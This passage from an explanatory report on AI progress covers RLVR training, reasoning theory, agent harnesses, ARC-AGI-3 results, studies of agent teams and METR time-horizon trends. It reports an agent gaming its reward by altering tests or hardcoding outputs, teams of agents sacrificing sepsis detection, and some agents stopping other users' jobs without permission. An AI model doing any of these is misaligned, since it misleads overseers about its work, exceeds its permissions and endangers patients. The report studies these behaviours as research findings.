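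Training an agent works the same way, except that an attempt is a long series of actions. In Beam's software tasks, the model edited a copy of a code repository, and tests in a separate environment checked whether the change worked. A typical attempt took 12 minutes, but about one update in five included an attempt that had lasted more than six hours. A model can pass without solving the task by altering the tests or writing the expected outputs directly into the code, so Reflection had another model inspect passing solutions and treated any that cheated as failures. Work that no program can check needs a different source of reward.

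### Reasoning before answering

RLVR rewards the model for a correct result without specifying how to reach it. If writing out intermediate steps leads to more correct answers, training makes the model write more of them. In this process, called inference-time reasoning, the model generates tokens to work through the problem before it answers or acts, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

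Longer reasoning takes more computation, so developers also train models to use fewer tokens. Beam has a setting for reasoning effort, and its training penalised longer outputs. On the software benchmark DeepSWE, the final version of Beam's agent specialist solved 41% of tasks on the first try at a high effort setting, and reinforcement learning had improved its results even at equal output length. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), about a closed model, describes a similar penalty. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then reasoned longer again and scored higher.

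Intermediate steps also help for a mathematical reason. A transformer does a lot of work in parallel, but a single pass has only as many sequential stages as the network has layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) makes this limit precise for networks whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In one pass, such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve.

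A person given five cups in a row and a long list of swaps would find the final order by updating the arrangement after each swap. No fixed-depth transformer can solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length, under the standard assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹. If the transformer can write down the arrangement after each swap, every step is easy. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem that, like this one, needs only a fixed amount of memory, if the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. Both results require a small change to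 how the network normalises its vectors.

These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a network with 61 layers might handle every list of swaps it is given in practice. The proofs cover standard attention, and variants such as Gated DeltaNet need their own analysis. The results do weaken the common objection that a transformer can't be intelligent because it does a fixed amount of computation per token. This limits a single pass, but a model that reasons in many passes escapes it. A trained model may not use the extra steps well, however. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning led the models to consider more alternatives but hardly to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

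### New skill or greater reliability?

People who accept that RLVR works still disagree about what it adds. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the magazine *Transformer*, gives the common view that most of what models know comes from pretraining and that RLVR refines how they reason with it. If that is right, more RLVR can't take a model far beyond its pretraining, and human-level AGI might need another source of skill.

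Researchers usually test this by letting a model try each problem many times and measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that RLVR models beat their base models (the pretrained models they started from) on pass@1, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when *k* was large. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after training the rates are 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, which makes the model much more useful, but pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

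Two groups soon replied. One trained for longer and reported that the range of problems the model could solve did grow. The other pointed out that a base model sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, and that checking the reasoning as well can change how it compares with the trained model.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in one set of experiments. They trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The usual result was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the larger model had rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. The outcome therefore depends on the base model, the training problems and the test,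 and neither side's original finding holds in general.

They also compared the methods that the 14-billion-parameter model used before and after training. After training, it used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is limited evidence of new skill, because a method absent from 16 attempts might appear in a thousand. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing methods can by itself widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

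The change RLVR makes can be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the RLVR model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RLVR model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the RLVR model always did, raised it to 13.2%. The base model could evidently do most of the work once a few tokens were chosen for it. The choice of those tokens still mattered, since the base model reached only 14.7% when it began with "Alright" and used its own top choice at the points of disagreement. The hybrid also solved more problems than the RLVR model over 256 attempts, 67.5% against 61.4%, so some of the narrowing seems avoidable.

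The effects of reinforcement learning are easier to examine in chess, because each position has a limited number of moves. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, and sometimes made a wrong move that the model already favoured even more likely.

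*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard RLVR has trouble going further. Problems on which every attempt fails produce no learning signal, yet these are the ones that most need a new way of reasoning. The paper proposes a curriculum that leads up to them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which training loses solutions that the base model finds only occasionally. It tests a way of keeping the trained model close to the base model where needed.

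On this evidence, RLVR mainly makes existing behaviour more reliable, and sometimes makes very rare behaviour common. Making rare behaviour common is hard to distinguish from teaching a new skill, because softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model could in principle produce any answer. For practical purposes, a solution that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts is new.

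Small gains in per-step reliability can greatly increase how often an agent finishes long tasks. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time, and can't recover from errors, finishes about 0.5% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 60%. These experiments are also small, and a larger run might behave differently. The main runs by Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million answers each, while Beam's run generated more than 100 million attempts.

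### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning once used little computation compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining computation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, while its pretraining used 6,144 of the same chips for slightly less than four weeks. Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 1.7 times as much chip-time as pretraining. The ratio of actual computation may differ, because the two stages don't use the chips equally efficiently.

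Khatri and colleagues found that success rates under RLVR follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

*R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. For example, greater numerical precision in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau in one company's training may therefore reflect a flaw in its recipe rather than a limit of RLVR.

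Other developers report no plateau. Meta found that Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, for both pass@1 and pass@16. Meta concludes that reliability improved without loss of diversity, but 16 attempts are too few to test the effect that Yue and colleagues described. Reflection also saw "no sign of a plateau". These reports are encouraging, but they can't show how far away the ceiling is, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale.

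When Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to nearly twice the computation used for fitting, one kept to the straight line and the other began to level off. Predictions were good for mathematics, on which both models had trained, and less reliable for coding and planning. Skills do sometimes transfer to tasks outside the training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's score on a web-browsing benchmark rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a period when its training included no browsing or search tasks. But no published law predicts how much of what a model learns on checkable tasks will transfer to the other things people do.

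### What developers disclose

The large documented models share three kinds of training: pretraining on a very large and varied body of data, fine-tuning on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Pretraining comes first, but the order of the other two varies. Beam's developers did fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, while the developers of the largest K2-Horizon model did reinforcement learning first. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 went through both stages twice, with the best outputs from the first round serving as demonstrations for the second. Several newer models add a merging stage, in which developers train separate specialists and combine them. One way to do this is on-policy distillation, where a single model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token.

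| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Beam | K2-Horizon (largest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 33 trillion | 23.8 trillion | 15.1 trillion |
| Pretraining data | Categories named, no shares given | Shares given by category | Published |
| Specialists | One per field, such as mathematics or coding | One for agent work and reasoning, one for alignment | Five, including search and tool use |
| How developers combine them | On-policy distillation | On-policy distillation | Merging the weights, then fine-tuning |

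Even these models divide their training time differently. The largest K2-Horizon model spent 4.7 days on reinforcement learning and 8.6 days on the fine-tuning that followed, while Beam had a short fine-tuning stage and a month of reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* is also a rare case in which the developers released the pretraining data and the software that generated the later training data.

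The companies with the strongest models disclose far less. OpenAI has named the methods used to train Astra but not their proportions. Meta published curves for Muse Spark's reinforcement learning without saying how much computation it used. *Life After Llama* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

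## The system around the model: memory, tools, copies and teams

A trained model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever an agent appears to remember has to be in the text its harness sends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likens the harness to an automatic prompt engineer, because it composes the model's input for every call without human help.

### The agent loop

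Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a program fails one of its tests. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the request and the history so far. The model reasons and then writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a command and its arguments. The call has no effect until the harness recognises it and runs the command. The harness then adds the output to the history and calls the model again with the longer history, and the model might open a file, edit a line and rerun the test. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

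Each pass lengthens the history, which eventually fills the context window. The crudest remedy is truncation, where the harness drops the oldest messages. In compaction, the model writes a summary that replaces the full history. A summary also loses detail, and the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. Many agents therefore also write notes to files, which stay intact and can be reopened later. The harness may also keep or discard the model's private reasoning from earlier steps. If it discards the reasoning, the history still shows the model's actions but not the reasons for them.

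OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, keep the reasoning in the history and summarise the history when it grows too long, and that OpenAI trains its models under the same conditions. According to Miessler's *I Think AGI Just Happened* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that works inside the messaging service Slack, runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers and connects to a customer's code, documents, data and support tickets. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol let different agents connect to the same tools.

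The recurring parts of a harness are the loop, tools (including code execution), an isolated environment to run them in, and a way to shorten the history. Products differ more in how long they keep notes, whether they act on a schedule, and whether they can start other agents. A harness is ordinary software, so a company can rewrite it without retraining the model. Whether notes and summaries can substitute for learning on the job is a separate question.

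### A test that humans were supposed to win

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of 135 small video games, is the best-documented case of what a harness contributes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's design paper, describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has a few keys, including one for undo, and can sometimes click on a cell. The game waits for each move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, so the games depend only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The foundation has made 25 of the games public. It uses a "semi-private" set of 55 to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

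The score rewards players for learning a game in few moves. For each level,

score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the player took and *h* is the human baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% and taking five times as many earns 4%, at which point ARC Prize stops the run. Later levels count for more, and levels that the player never completes count as zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

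To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco (486, according to the paper). Each person could try a game only once and was prompted to stop after about 20 minutes. Around ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game can be solved by humans, but most people do considerably worse than 100%. The counts for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 people finished the game called bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set. momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects that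 this scoring guarantees a high result for humans and penalizes anything slightly below it. The objection is a fair criticism of the early headlines, which compared 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI. Under this scoring, a model with a score near 100% has also done much better than a typical person.

### The same model with a better memory

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carried only the model's visible reply into the next turn. It argued that a future AGI should not need a harness built for the task, and that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. As evidence, it cited a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on another game, bp35. The example is ambiguous because neither game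 was among the three that the harness builders were asked to target, and people also found bp35 harder than tr87.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, a surprisingly low result for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and found two faults in the test harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 40 at once.

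OpenAI reran the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with the same weights, but with retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's co-creator, accepted most of the criticism. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but allowed general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if the settings and the cost are reported.

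ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's model, that carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. Neither gives the model extra tools, such as code execution, by default.

On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. On the games Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

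ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned. This hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% with reasoning off to 99.9% at the "high" setting. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the maximum. The score may be lower at "low" than with reasoning off because the Standard harness keeps visible replies but deletes private reasoning. With reasoning off, the model has to think in its visible reply, whereas at "low" some of that thinking becomes private and is lost.

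The runs with reasoning off also suggest that retained reasoning isn't the main cause of the gap. Those runs had no private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. Most of that gain presumably came from a better record of the game itself.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that an AI that managed to finish a game would still need much more exploration than a person, and that this would continue to separate the two. It now describes a more binary pattern, in which a frontier model that has understood the rules plays about as efficiently as people do. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the order of its planned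 moves, which may explain its efficiency.

Other developers caught up within about two months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model and does not name the harness. Its score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score, so the near-perfect scores that followed probably come from the same kind of test.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Standard |
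| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 72.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 96.4% | Not stated, probably Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.5% | Not stated, probably Provider Adapter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% | Not stated, probably Provider Adapter |
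| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% | Not stated, probably Provider Adapter |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.0% | Not stated, probably Provider Adapter |

The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 5.8%. If it was tested in the Standard harness, comparing its score with the scores near 100% would exaggerate the gap between open and closed models.

### Does the ability belong to the weights or the system?

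TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* bases its claim on Astra's two scores, 62.7% in a minimal harness and 99.9% in a better one. It points out that many outlets compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the minimal harness. But the headline is too strong. In the minimal harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, a bigger difference than the 37 points Astra gained from the better harness. A good harness helps a model use the ability it has, and a weaker model has less to use. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

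The boundary between model and harness also moves. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the products that companies sell as models. Its precedent is inference-time reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3 and which OpenAI later trained into its model o1. Since OpenAI now trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, testing a model without them puts it in conditions it was not prepared for.

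Models have also begun to build parts of their own harnesses. In a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote map readers, planners and, for one maze game, separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills, starts subagents and rewrites its own prompt as it plays. It seems reasonable to credit a model with tools it writes unaided, but not with a strategy that an engineer wrote after studying the game. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the strategy came from Nvidia.

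Chollet's rule is a sensible way to apply this to AGI. Under it, we judge the model together with a general-purpose harness, since nobody uses the weights alone, and count any task-specific help against the claim. By that standard, Astra did master ARC-AGI-3.

### Four proposed forms

If human-level AI is a system, it might take several forms. The most familiar proposal is a **single remote worker**, one agent that does a job through a computer as an employee working from home would. Claude Tag is a clear example. Anyone in a Slack channel can ask it to reproduce a software bug and propose a fix, turn a discussion into a document, or post a sales summary every Monday. Miessler defines AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge worker, and was 85% sure in July 2026 that Claude Tag met the definition. Miessler expected AGI to arrive as a product, and argues that the missing piece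 was integration with a company's records and habits, not a better model. This plausibly explains why companies had been slow to replace staff. But Miessler based the judgment about Claude Tag on its documentation and a presentation, and the story in Miessler's post of an employee replaced by a single prompt is imaginary. The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, is better evidence of how much remote work they can do.

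A second proposal is **many copies of one model**. A model's weights are a file, so a company with one capable agent can run as many copies as it has chips for. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages such a group would have over a human organisation. Its members could exchange information very quickly, they would be less likely to have conflicting aims, and a coordinator could deal with each of them directly without layers of management. Coding products already include teams of agents that share a task list and message each other.

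Eric Drexler's 2019 model, Comprehensive AI Services, replaces the general agent with a collection of specialised services. Each service has a bounded task, and very high ability comes from coordinating them. No single service needs to be generally intelligent or to pursue goals outside its task.

Tomašev and colleagues develop this into **a network of unequal agents**, which they call patchwork AGI. Their example is a financial report that no agent in the network could produce alone. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary. The agents may belong to different owners and may buy each other's services. Their argument is mainly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so customers will choose cheaper models that are good enough, and progress will come from routing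 each task to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy. It might not arrive on a clear date, and people could miss it.

Prices support part of this argument. TNW reports that Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times as much as Sol, so a business with a lot of routine work has good reason to send most of it to a smaller model. But the smaller models are cheaper general models, and their specialisation is mostly in their tools and instructions. Training has also moved away from separate specialists. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Beam and K2-Horizon were each made by training specialist models and then merging them into one, and there would be little reason to merge them if a collection of specialists worked better.

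The patchwork argument also starts from the weakness of individual agents. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and cited time horizons of under three hours on software tasks. Models have since far exceeded those time horizons. As individual agents become more general, fewer tasks require a network, although the case for using cheap models on easy tasks remains.

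In the patchwork account, coordination among weaker agents produces AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead treats coordination among many agents that are already AGIs as a route to superintelligence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) questions the idea of a single human-level mind, arguing that human intelligence is itself collective. Like Bakshi's point about institutions, this argument explains why groups matter but doesn't show that AI systems will form good ones.

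Researchers also disagree about how similar the agents in a group should be. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for diverse agents that can correct each other's blind spots, and warns that relying on a single system leads to monoculture. Because copies of one model are alike, they are easy to coordinate but likely to make the same mistakes, which makes them poor critics of each other.

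### How well teams of agents work

*From AGI to ASI* and Tomašev et al. suggest that a group's intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how densely they interact. Two studies from late 2026 tested teams of current models and found that how the team is organised matters at least as much.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and assigned each to a programmer. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so to catch 95% of them, even perfect software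 would have to treat 27 people at $4,000 each and discharge the others at $500 each, averaging $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed safety far more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a better team, and success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another.

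The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will act. Agents assigned one part of the program were less likely to test the whole, and those that noticed a danger were less likely to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the recommender.

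The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Letting the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the whole team one shared job, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent worked for a different person and had to share a scarce resource with the others. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging software changes. In every setting, a coordinator, a single agent that received everyone's requests, did better than the separate agents.

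When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams scored lower. Paliskara and colleagues link this especially to computing used on jobs that were never finished, but also to when agents started and how many took part. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 never stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but GPT and Qwen agents did so four to seven times per run.

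In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. When each patient's details arrived in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the coordinator. When the details were scattered across several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 57% and the coordinator's to 93%. The coordinator has every fact in one context, while team members have to share facts before acting on them. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's agents did better when they relied on shared patient notes and could not message each other (81%) than when they could (70%).

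Most of these failures were easy to fix once the researchers knew the cause. Three added instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients alternatives, raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Teams in the software queue also outperformed the coordinator when they had a leader who knew the order of priority and announced which change to drop. But each setting needed different fixes, and people had to find them, whereas an organisation that could do human-level work unsupervised would have to find them itself.

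Both studies used situations designed to create conflict, so they don't show how often teams fail in ordinary work. Teams can also succeed. According to Paliskara and colleagues, many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof may suit a team particularly well, because all the agents share a goal and a computer can check whether the pieces fit. Hospital triage and shared budgets lack both advantages. On present evidence, many copies of a capable model can usefully extend the work of a single agent, but they don't automatically form a capable organisation.

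### Where the system runs and who can use it

All four forms depend on data centres. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up 1.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H100 chips and leave no room for a KV cache. Smaller models can run on a single powerful computer, and a harness can run on an ordinary laptop, but the largest models reach their users over a network. The supply of chips therefore limits how many copies of a model can work at once, but not how many copies of its weights can be stored. A robot would add a body to this system and might still rely on a distant data centre for its slower thinking.

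Whether a task is worth giving to an agent depends on what the agent costs to run. If an agent makes 500 calls to Astra, each with a history of 200,000 tokens, the 100 million input tokens cost $1,000 at list price, before any discount for text that the server has already processed. Using compaction to keep the history to 20,000 tokens would reduce the bill to $100, so better memory can make an agent cheaper as well as more able.

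Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. By this measure, Astra needed less experience than people to learn the games, but cost many times as much. Miessler guesses that for many office jobs an agent will cost between 1% and 50% of the human worker's pay. The range is wide because no one yet knows much about the cost of replacing a whole job.

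The most capable systems may not be for sale. Public benchmarks can easily miss an internal model like the one behind the Navier–Stokes result. ARC Prize mainly tests publicly available models. When it tests an unreleased one, its deadline for publishing the score is 30 days after the model's release, so a model that stays internal has no deadline. Outsiders would then learn about the model only from the results its developer chose to announce. If human-level AGI first appears this way, its first form is more likely to be a team of copies doing research inside an AI company than a remote worker that anyone can hire.

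## The view that the current paradigm is enough

Few leaders of major laboratories state this view as plainly as Greg Brockman, who predicts that OpenAI's approach "is going to go to AGI". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is more cautious. Transformer reports that he said on a podcast that existing techniques might "just scale up to [AGI] with some innovation", but put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. Outside the laboratories, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* holds that the best way to forecast AI progress "is to extrapolate from current LLM [large language model] scaling".

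The argument behind these statements has four premises:

1. Models have become more capable as developers have used more computing power and training.
2. Developers can keep increasing both.
3. Weaknesses that once looked fundamental have shrunk without a change of foundation.
4. AI now speeds up AI research, so progress may accelerate before any limit takes hold.

If all four hold for long enough, human-level AGI should arrive as a larger and better-trained version of what already exists. This only requires the transformer to be good enough to reach human level before other designs do, even if a better design is possible.

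### Progress in hours of human work

A benchmark stops being informative once models score near 100%, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 within months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead rates a model by the length of task it can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model makes about eight attempts at each task, and a logistic curve relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

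P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works on it. It is also a poor measure of reliability. If β were 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete 80% of five-hour tasks and 95% of one-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

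METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The most recent paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, which is reasonably close to 3.6 given that METR changed the tasks in between.

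The scale is least reliable for the longest tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

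Doubling the human time a task takes doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour, so part of the rapid growth between 2023 and early 2025 came from a range in which longer tasks are barely harder. This doesn't explain the growth since then, from one hour to 27.

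### What the trend implies

If the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

H(m) = 27 × 2^(m/d) hours

A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours, which is 6.2 doublings. The table compares METR's doubling time with one twice as long.

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
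| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | August 2030 |

If the starting point were off by a factor of 2.3, the dates in the middle column would move by only about four months. They depend far more on the future doubling time than on the exact starting point.

One published forecast gives a rough check on this sort of extrapolation. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. By March, Cotra thought that guess was much too low, because METR already estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, though it comes from different tasks.

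A common objection is that a fitted curve shows how fast something has happened, but not why it happened or when it will stop. One simple mechanism would produce this trend. Suppose an agent has a constant chance *e* of a fatal mistake at each step. It completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to one half when *n* is about 0.69/*e*, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If so, longer horizons require only that the model do more reliably what it can already do, and RLVR mainly improves reliability. This explanation becomes less convincing as tasks get longer. A year-long project involves more than repeating a day's work, because the person doing it learns about the project along the way and may have to change the plan partway through.

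Reinforcement learning's growing share of computing is also a reason to expect a slowdown. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share became sizeable. When developers used less than 4% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, they could increase it about 27-fold by making the two equal. Beam's developers already use more for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Beyond that point, computing for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole computing budget. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

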